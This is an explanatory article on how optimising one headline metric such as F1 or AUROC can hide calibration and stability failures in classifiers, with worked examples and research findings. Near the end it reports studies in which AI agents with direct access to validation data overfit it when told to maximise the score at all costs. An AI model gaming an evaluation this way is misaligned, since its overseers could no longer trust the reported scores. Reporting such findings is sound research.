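# Goodhart's law in the evaluation of classifiers: how one headline metric can hide failures of calibration and stability

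## Classifiers, their metrics and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a remark to this effect about monetary policy in 1975. In machine learning, the law applies to the evaluation of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, such as spam or ordinary mail, and malignant or benign tumours. Researchers and companies usually tune classifiers, rank them and report their performance using one headline metric, typically accuracy, F1 or AUROC. A classifier can score very well on any of these and still give probabilities that do not match how often the predicted outcomes occur, or perform much worse in June than it did in January.

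### Score, threshold and label

A binary classifier labels each case positive or negative in two steps. It first computes a score, a number that is higher the more likely the case is to be positive. The score may be a probability between 0 and 1, but it need not be. The classifier then labels the case positive, or "flags" it, if the score is above a threshold, and negative otherwise.

A learning algorithm produces the scores from past examples. The threshold is a separate choice, and changing it requires no retraining. A lower threshold catches more positive cases but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. A threshold fixed for use is called an operating point.

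### One confusion matrix

People evaluate a classifier at an operating point by running it on cases whose true class they know and counting the outcomes in a table called the confusion matrix. If they run a classifier A on 10,000 cases and 200 of them are positive, the prevalence, which is the share of cases that are truly positive, is 2%.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
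| A flags the case | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives, or false alarms) | 240 |
| A does not flag it | 40 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,720 (true negatives) | 9,760 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of cases with the right label, here (160 + 9,720) / 10,000, or 98.8%. This is only 0.8 percentage points higher than the 98.0% accuracy of a program that labels every case negative and so finds no positive cases.

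Accuracy is nonetheless very common. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT used accuracy, while AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL, a health conference. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because a language model sorted the papers.

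Precision and recall keep the large block of true negatives from swamping everything else. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, for classifier A 160/240 = 0.667. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, 160/200 = 0.80. (Doctors know them as positive predictive value and sensitivity.) F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.80 / (0.667 + 0.80) = 0.727

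F1 can also be calculated from the counts, as twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors. Here that is 320 / (320 + 80 + 40), or 0.727 again. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers it averages. A program that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of these is 0.51, but the F1 is 0.04.

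Reducing four counts to one number inevitably loses information. Opitz (2024) makes this point in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* by comparing classifier evaluation to a marathon. Runners agree that they are competing on time over a distance, and a clock measures it. In classifier evaluation, people use "the metric" for both what they want to know and the instrument they measure it with, and it is easy to pick the instrument without saying what it should measure. Opitz surveyed shared tasks, competitions in which teams run their systems on the same data, and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for the metric that decided the ranking.

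### ROC curve, AUROC, calibration and stability

Every threshold produces its own confusion matrix. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the classifier flags, across all possible thresholds. Classifier A's operating point lies on such a curve, at a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 80/9,800, or 0.8%.

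AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the classes apart and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

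A confusion matrix does not determine the AUROC. Classifier A's test set has 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. In 1,555,200 of these pairs (160 × 9,720), the positive case lies above the threshold and the negative case does not, so the positive case has the higher score. In 3,200 pairs (40 × 80), the reverse is true. In the other 401,600 pairs, both cases lie on the same side of the threshold, and the matrix does not show which one scored higher. Classifier A, with its F1 of 0.727, could therefore have any AUROC from 0.793 to 0.998.

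Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 cases given a probability of 0.3 turn out positive. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can separate the classes well but be poorly calibrated, or the other way round.

Stability is how little a classifier's performance, the workload it creates or its confidence ranking (the order of its predictions from most to least certain) changes over time, with a new data source or after retraining. A confusion matrix shows neither calibration nor stability, because it contains labels instead of probabilities and covers one batch of cases.

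### What a deployment needs

What a hospital or a security company needs from a classifier depends on the consequences of its errors, how many flagged cases staff can review, and how common positive cases are, so a high F1 is not a goal in itself.

The costs determine where the threshold should lie. As Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, puts it, each case should get the label with the lowest expected cost. Write c_FP for the cost of a false alarm and c_FN for the cost of a miss, and let correct labels cost nothing. Now take a case that is positive with probability p. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Leaving it alone costs p × c_FN on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

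(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: flag the case when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 0.09. A classifier using this threshold flags many cases that are probably negative, up to odds of ten to one against. In Elkan's example, a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

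With equal costs the threshold is 1/2, and using accuracy implicitly assumes equal costs. Flores and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total error cost when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. When the costs differ, the two rankings can differ too. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10, classifier A's 40 misses and 80 false alarms cost 40 × 10 + 80 = 480 units. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 20 more positive cases but raise 120 more false alarms. The total cost would fall to 20 × 10 + 200 = 400 units, but accuracy would also fall, to 97.8%, which is lower than the accuracy of labelling everything negative.

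Van Calster and colleagues insist that the costs should come from medicine, not from a search for the threshold that maximises some statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is a threshold of 10%. By the rule above, this means that failing to give a woman with a malignant tumour advanced surgery is nine times as bad as giving it to a woman who did not need it, so surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. When the developers asked clinicians in different countries, the answers ranged from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). For many deployments, then, the operational criterion is a range of cost ratios rather than a single one.

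The rule also requires p to be the real probability, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.05 to each case in a group where 15% are positive, a threshold of 1/11 leaves the whole group unflagged, although every case in it was worth flagging. A deployment that sets its threshold by costs therefore needs a calibrated classifier, whatever the headline metric.

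The rule treats each case on its own, so limited review capacity changes the problem. Flores and colleagues distinguish such independent decisions from decisions under a quota, where staff can act on only the K cases with the highest scores. Suppose the staff behind classifier A can review only 100 of the 240 cases it flags. If its true positives have the highest scores, the staff will find 100 positive cases. If its 80 false alarms have the highest scores, the staff will find 20. Precision, recall and F1 are the same either way, because the confusion matrix is the same.

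Such quotas are common. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, examined a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. The shortage reduced the benefit the hospital could get from the model and changed the best way to allocate the beds. Malware analysts can examine only a small fraction of what arrives. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, cite a count by the security company Kaspersky of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025.

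The share of cases a classifier misses under a fixed alert quota depends heavily on where it is used. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* concerns a model that uses data from the first six hours of an intensive-care stay to predict death within 30 days. In one hospital database, MIMIC-IV, catching 90% of the deaths meant flagging 37 of every 100 patients. With alerts limited to 10 in 100 patients, the model caught 52% of the deaths. In a second database, eICU-CRD, catching 90% meant flagging 75 of every 100 patients, which no ward could use, and the model caught only 34% under the 10% limit.

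Precision depends on prevalence, even if the classifier doesn't change. If classifier A is used in a population where 20 of 10,000 cases are positive instead of 200, and its recall stays at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 0.8%, it catches 16 positive cases and raises about 81 false alarms. Precision falls from two in three to about one in six, and the staff spend most of their time on false alarms.

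### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's sentence

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for something they could steer more directly. Many chose a monetary aggregate, a measure of the quantity of money, and each country picked the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some trouble was to be expected after the oil shock and the jump in inflation. But in his own account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway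 line" and based it on limited observation, not on a theory.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, people would marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the correlation would break down once the government tried to use it to control births.

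The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes between them. She drew on Keith Hoskin, who had put the law in similar words a year earlier.

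In his own account, Goodhart treats Strathern's sentence as a restatement of the same concept, but the two claims differ slightly. Goodhart described how the relationship between a quantity that policy-makers could steer and one that they cared about fares when policy changes. Strathern's sentence is about the measure itself. It includes no second quantity or mechanism, and it is categorical where Goodhart wrote "tend to", which makes it easier to apply to anything but harder to test. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later distinguished several failures that go by the name Goodhart's law.

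The difference matters for classifiers because the monetary case depends on people reacting to the policy. Goodhart himself has studied a close parallel in machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and then publishes it. The people it scores, such as credit applicants, adjust their data to look better, which makes the predictions too high.

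When a research team picks the classifier with the best F1, the pressure acts on the team, which decides what to build, tune and throw away, while the test cases do not react. Goodhart notes in an aside that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour to do so. This aside fits the team's situation better than the monetary story does.

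Goodhart's wording still applies if one names the regularity. Among the classifiers that people might build for a task, those with a higher headline metric presumably also tend to do better on the operational criterion, which is why people use the metric. When people choose a classifier by this number alone, calibration, stability and the other qualities it does not measure might improve along with it. They might also vary with no relation to it, in which case the team has neglected them. Or the effort to raise the number might make them worse, and only this would be Goodhart's law in the strict sense.

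Herzog and colleagues, who quote Strathern's sentence at the start of their paper, have evidence against the first of these answers, at least for Android malware. They tested ten classifiers, and four versions of a further system, on 30 months of apps, with four different limits on how many apps analysts could label each month. The method with the highest F1 did not have the most reliable confidence ranking under any of the four limits. One would expect such a gap if the pursuit of F1 had damaged the ranking, but also if nobody had been looking at the ranking.

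## How choosing by a metric separates it from the goal

A gap like the one in Herzog and colleagues' malware tests can arise in three different ways, and people call all three Goodhart's law.

A blind spot is a quality that the metric does not measure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability a classifier gives leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though the probabilities become far too low. This holds for any classifier, including one that nobody has tuned.

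When a team compares many classifiers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gap between the metric and the goal widens, even if everyone acts honestly. Part of the winner's lead is real. The rest comes from luck or from something else that happens to raise the score, and this part grows with the number of candidates.

Gaming a metric means deliberately raising it without advancing the goal, for example by dropping the hardest cases from the test set.

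In principle, one can distinguish a metric's blind spots from the effects of selection and gaming. A blind spot is present even with a single untuned classifier. The effect of selection depends on how many candidates the team compared, and the part due to luck disappears on fresh test data. Gaming tends to leave traces near the thresholds or targets that earn rewards, such as a cluster of results just above a pass mark.

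### Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A metric's blind spot is not in itself a Goodhart effect, because it exists before anyone optimises the metric. They divide the ways selection and gaming can cause the collapse into four variants.

In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. A team that picks the best of 100 models on a test set of 300 cases will usually pick one that was lucky on those cases. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because the team can use Bayesian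 statistics to work out how far to discount a high score. The discount corrects the team's expectations, but if all the scores are equally noisy, it does not change which model ranks first.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built for. For a model that predicts a disease from routine measurements, AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.85 may track quality quite well. An AUROC of 0.99 is more likely to come from a data leak, such as a blood test that doctors order only after making the diagnosis. A team that selects the model with the highest AUROC will therefore tend to choose one with a leak.

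In the causal variant, the people who use the metric change the relationship between metric and goal. They may act on a shared cause of the two, on a step between them, or on the metric directly. For instance, careful labelling improves both a classifier's F1 and its probabilities, so the two may rise together across a company's projects. If a team then raises F1 only by tuning the threshold, the probabilities don't change, so the higher F1 no longer indicates better probabilities.

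The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. If a hospital announces that it will buy only models with an AUROC above 0.9, a vendor can look for a data set on which its model scores above 0.9. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Hennessy and Goodhart model another adversarial case, in which credit applicants adjust their data to suit a published formula.

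The regressional and extremal variants are forms of selection. Gaming falls under the causal and adversarial variants, although the causal variant can also result from an honest mistake. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force because Goodhart described regularities that broke down, whereas under regressional selection the metric can remain a good guide to the goal.

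### The best of 100 models

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, meaning everything in the metric that is not the goal. Suppose that G and ξ are independent across the models a team might build, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team builds 100 models and keeps the one with the highest M.

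The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.414. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's metric is therefore about 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55 goal standard deviations above average. Its expected goal value follows from

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = M / 2

and is about 1.77. The factor of one half also follows from symmetry: G and ξ have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a high sum.

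Suppose the models' true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and chance in the test set adds error with a standard deviation of one point. The team will report an accuracy of about 83.5% for the model it chooses, but that model's true accuracy will be about 81.8%. The highest true accuracy among the 100 models is about 82.5%, but the team cannot tell which model has it.

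Half of the winner's lead on the metric did not carry over to the goal, but the team still did much better than if it had picked a model at random. With 1,000 models, the winner's metric would be 4.58 and its goal value 2.29. Both the goal value and the gap between it and the metric would be larger than with fewer models.

Selection does make the metric less useful for comparing the remaining candidates. The correlation between the metric M and the goal G is 0.71 over all models, 0.38 among the top 10% by metric, and 0.30 among the top 1%.

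### Benign, weak and strong forms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three forms of the law by what happens to the expected value of the goal as the minimum required metric keeps rising. In the benign form, the correlation between metric and goal among the remaining candidates falls to zero, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the expected goal never gets past some level below its maximum, so further selection achieves little or nothing. In the strong form, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

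The example of the 100 models is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the normal case stays benign even if goal and discrepancy depend on each other, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for that of the discrepancy and c for their covariance. Among candidates whose metric exceeds a high bar m, the expected goal is then approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

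The term a + c is the covariance between goal and metric over all candidates, and it does not depend on m. If the metric is positively correlated with the goal before selection, no amount of selection makes the metric harmful in the normal case.

This depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make very large discrepancies practically impossible. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, very large values are rare but do occur, and a single one can determine which model is chosen.

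Suppose, for example, that the metric equals the goal, except that each model has a 1% chance of containing a data leak. A leak raises the metric by an amount that varies widely, is unrelated to quality, and is always far larger than the differences in quality between models. If no candidate has a leak, the team picks the best model. Otherwise it picks the model with the largest boost from a leak, whose goal value is on average 0. With ten models, the probability of no leak is 0.99^10 = 0.904 and the best model has an expected goal value of 1.54, so the winner's goal value is on average 0.904 × 1.54 = 1.39. With 100 models, this average falls to 0.366 × 2.51 = 0.92.

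| Models compared | Winner's metric, normal discrepancy | Winner's goal value, normal discrepancy | Winner's goal value, rare large leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With leaks, a team that compares 1,000 models does no better than one that picks at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same pattern when the goal is bounded and the discrepancy between metric and goal has a power-law tail. As selection becomes stronger, the expected value of the goal first rises, then falls back to the average for an unselected candidate. They call this a strong Goodhart effect because metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definitions, it is a weak effect because the goal returns to its average, not its minimum.

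Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the discrepancy between the metric and the goal depends on the goal. If the two are independent, a better model always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the goal cannot go below zero, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, so selection drives the goal towards zero. Leaks could plausibly have a similar effect, because a model that relies on a leaked field may have learned little else. The model whose score the leak raises most may then also be the worst in use.

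Choosing the option with the best metric score can give a poor result even when the metric correlates strongly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose goal was given by a formula for user satisfaction. The metric used the same formula, but with a wrong value for how strongly past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the correlation between metric and goal was 0.8. The setting with the best metric score had a goal value of 986, while the best goal value in any setting was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this toy example as compelling evidence about practice.

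The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes extreme, often with a metric that can grow without limit, whereas F1 and AUROC cannot exceed 1. For classifiers, the theorems are mainly useful as a reason to check whether the top models scored well because of their quality or because of a rare, large discrepancy between the metric and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave for future work the question of how common heavy-tailed discrepancies are in real applications.

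### AUROC values just above the pass mark

Medical researchers often use verbal labels for AUROC values. In one common scheme, 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 is "excellent" and anything higher is "outstanding". In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these cut-offs have no scientific basis and suspected that some researchers aim for them anyway.

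To find out, they ran a text-extraction program on more than 19 million abstracts from the PubMed database and collected 306,888 AUROC values, just under a third of which were confidence limits. They sorted the main estimates into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. They left out values with a single decimal place, because rounding alone would have produced spikes. Nobody knows what the distribution would look like if researchers ignored the cut-offs, but it should be smooth.

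The reported estimates showed clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls just below, involving thousands of values. The distributions of the confidence limits were generally smoother, as expected if authors care mostly about the main estimate. A general preference for better models would shift the whole distribution upwards without producing a step at 0.8.

White and colleagues list many ways to get a score over a cut-off. Researchers can try hundreds of subsets of predictors, remove cases that are hard to fit, choose the best random seed or round 0.79 up to 0.8. Some may believe they are following standard practice, so the excesses probably come from both gaming and unwitting selection.

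Publication bias could also explain the pattern. If editors and reviewers prefer "excellent" models, they will publish a paper with an AUROC of 0.81 but not one with 0.79, even if every author is honest. White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and does not select papers for novelty or impact. They found a similar pattern there, with many more values just above 0.8, which is evidence against journals as the main cause. Authors may still have decided not to write up a model that reached only 0.79, or left its value out of the abstract, the only part of each paper the study covered. The study also did not examine calibration, so it shows that published AUROCs are inflated, but not that the effort to raise them made the models worse in other ways.

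### Choosing by one metric and judging by another

Even without gaming, the choice of metric can decide which model ranks first. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan, 2022) compares a logistic regression with a random forest (an average of many decision trees), both trained on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. Random forests are trained to reduce Gini impurity, which the paper calculates on test cases as the average of 1 − p. The logistic regression had the lower cross-entropy (0.36 against 0.48), and the forest had the lower impurity (0.19 against 0.24). Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.89 respectively.

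Tafvizi and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, and recommend AUROC for such comparisons because it is almost never a training objective. But the two objectives also reward different behaviour. For a case that is positive with probability 0.7, a model that predicts 0.7 has an expected impurity of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a model that predicts 1.0 has an expected impurity of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Impurity in this form therefore rewards overconfidence, whereas cross-entropy penalises it heavily. A hospital that needs real probabilities should take the difference in cross-entropy seriously, because AUROC does not measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. The excesses that White and colleagues found also show that researchers can target AUROC even if no algorithm trains on it. Among people aged 25 or under, the forest did better on both objectives,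 including the one the other model was trained on.

*Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that people typically train neural networks on cross-entropy but evaluate them by accuracy or an F-score.

Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007), in *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, measured on a larger scale how much performance is lost when the selection metric differs from the evaluation metric. They trained about 2,000 models of ten types on each of eleven problems. Using nine metrics, including accuracy, F1, AUROC and cross-entropy, they picked the best model by one metric on a selection set of 100 to 1,000 cases, then checked on separate test data how far it fell short of the best model by another.

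When the candidates included poorly calibrated models, choosing by AUROC or accuracy quite often led to a model with a worse cross-entropy than a trivial one that gives every case the same probability, the share of positives in the training data. Recalibrating all the models on just 1,000 extra cases removed the problem. In this experiment, selection by AUROC took no account of calibration but did not damage it.

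In the same experiment, when only 100 or 200 cases were available for selection, choosing among recalibrated models by cross-entropy gave the lowest loss on all nine metrics, lower even than choosing by the metric used for the final judgement. A team with a small selection set that wants the highest F1 should therefore select by cross-entropy rather than by F1. With larger selection sets, selecting by F1 was the best way to find a model with a high F1, but it remained one of the least reliable ways to find a model that did well on the other metrics.

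Skalak and colleagues also found that the metrics generally agreed more closely among the best models than among mediocre ones, unlike in the normal-distribution example above, where the correlation weakens at the top. Their explanation is that it is hard for a model to be nearly optimal by one metric and poor by another. How closely the metrics agree at the top depends on the problem. Boosted decision trees led on both AUROC and squared error in predicting forest cover, but on a medical problem a different type of model led on each metric.

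Metrics can also improve together in training. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, trained deep neural networks with losses designed for uncertain error costs. This gave better results than training on cross-entropy for accuracy, squared error and AUROC, as well as for misclassification costs.

### What reused test sets show

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for many years, but two studies in 2019 found that the rankings on these benchmarks still had value. This suggests that selecting classifiers by their test scores does not usually do serious harm.

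Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Each percentage point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If repeated tuning had adapted the models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets.

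The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform that ranks machine-learning entries on a public part of the test set during the competition and on a private part at the end. It compared the two scores and found little or no overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets, or with public and private parts that differed systematically.

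Later work largely confirms this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose their settings on either a validation set or the test set, which textbooks advise against. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy, but the average gain was usually smaller than the variation between runs. In 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 there was no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of the models hardly changed when all were tuned the same way.

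Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation: successful strategies are short. They let AI agents develop models with feedback from a validation set, and had another program compress each strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (word pieces). Fresh agents that saw only this prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance. So little information can pass through such a prompt that it cannot carry much of the validation set's luck. If a model depends on n validation cases only through one of N possible messages, then with probability 1 − δ its measured and true error rates differ by at most

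√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

This grows very slowly with N. In another of their experiments, agents could submit up to 50 models and learned only whether each one beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation cases, a similar bound still limited the error to 4.7 percentage points after seven improvements.

When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs, that result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that agents also overfit when they repeatedly keep the best of several candidates on a reused evaluation set, although their true performance improves a good deal as well. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows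 only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With many criteria, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions in the worst case.

These findings compare a metric on one set of cases with the same metric on another, so they don't cover qualities that the metric leaves out. The discrepancy ξ combines the luck of the test set with whatever the metric omits. Fresh cases reveal the luck but not the omission, which is the same on both sets. If every entrant in a Kaggle competition scored by AUROC had submitted probabilities half as high as they should be, the public and private scores would still agree just as closely.

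Roelofs and colleagues explicitly leave distribution shift out of their study, and Recht and colleagues' results show why it needs separate attention. The old ranking of ImageNet models was still reliable for identifying the best ones, but the top model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% on the new images.

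## What F1 rewards and what it ignores

F1 ignores true negatives, one of the four counts in the confusion matrix. Classifier A correctly classifies 9,720 negative cases, wrongly flags 80, and has an F1 of 0.727. If its test set had contained only 200 negative cases and it had still wrongly flagged 80, its F1 would be the same, but it would have raised a false alarm on 40% of the negative cases instead of 0.8%.

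F1 also changes if the classes swap roles. If a team treats the negative class as the positive one, classifier A has 9,720 true positives and the same 120 errors, so its F1 is 19,440/19,560, or 0.994. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious. Their example is classifying tumours as benign or malignant, a task for which researchers have used F1.

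True negatives do not enter the F1 formula, but the number of negative cases still affects the score because negative cases produce false alarms. If classifier A keeps its recall of 0.80 and its false positive rate of 0.8%, its F1 is about 0.27 at a prevalence of 0.2%, 0.73 at 2% and 0.87 at 20%. Two hospitals with different prevalence therefore cannot compare their models by F1.

Prevalence also determines what F1 a useless program can reach. A program that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, so its F1 is

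2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence).

A classifier that labels every case positive has an F1 of 0.04 at a prevalence of 2%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.89 at 80%. An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is therefore no better than labelling every case positive.

### Two classifiers with the same F1

Suppose classifier B runs on the same 10,000 cases as classifier A but flags fewer of them. It catches 120 of the 200 positive cases, misses 80 and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 240/(240 + 10 + 80), the same as A's.

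| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases caught | 160 | 120 |
| Positive cases missed | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.923 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 false alarm | 120 | 90 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1.75 false alarms | 150 | 150 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 480 | 810 |

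A catches 40 more positive cases than B and raises 70 more false alarms. A is therefore better when a miss does more harm than 70/40 = 1.75 false alarms, and B is better when it does less. If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, choosing B instead of A increases the total harm by more than two thirds, a difference that F1 does not show.

Tuning for F1 can also increase costs. In the earlier example, lowering classifier A's threshold reduced its total cost from 480 to 400 units. The same change reduces its F1 from 0.727 to 0.621, so a team that tunes for F1 would reject the lower threshold.

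### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

The break-even ratio of 1.75 follows from the F1 of A and B and is not peculiar to these two classifiers. The threshold at which F1 is highest shows why.

Twice the true positives plus all the errors is the same as the number of positive cases plus the number of flagged cases. F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × true positives / (positive cases + flagged cases).

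Now flag one more case, which is positive with probability p. On average, the numerator grows by 2p, and the denominator grows by 1. A fraction rises when the ratio of what one adds to its top and bottom is higher than the fraction itself, just as a student's average rises with a mark above the average. Flagging the case therefore raises F1 when

2p > F1, or p > F1/2.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best attainable F1. A team that flags cases from most to least likely therefore maximizes F1 by stopping when the probability drops to half of the F1 it has reached.

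If 0.727 is the best F1 that classifier A can reach, its F1-optimal threshold is half that, 0.364. By the cost rule, this threshold minimises total cost when a miss is (1 − 0.364)/0.364 = 1.75 times as costly as a false alarm, which is also the ratio at which A and B have equal total cost. In general, the implied ratio is 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the best attainable value.

| Best attainable F1 | F1-optimal threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
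|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.727 | 0.364 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Tuning for F1 thus weights false positives against false negatives by how good the classifier is, rather than by how much harm each error does. In the ADNEX example, tuning for F1 would produce the recommended threshold of 10% only if the best F1 were 0.2. If better data raised the best F1 to 0.8, the F1-optimal threshold would rise to 40%, even though missing a malignant tumour would be just as harmful.

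Maximizing F1 also means weighting a miss at least as heavily as a false alarm, because F1 cannot exceed 1. For a spam filter, losing a genuine message is usually worse than letting spam through, and whenever it is, the F1-optimal threshold is too low.

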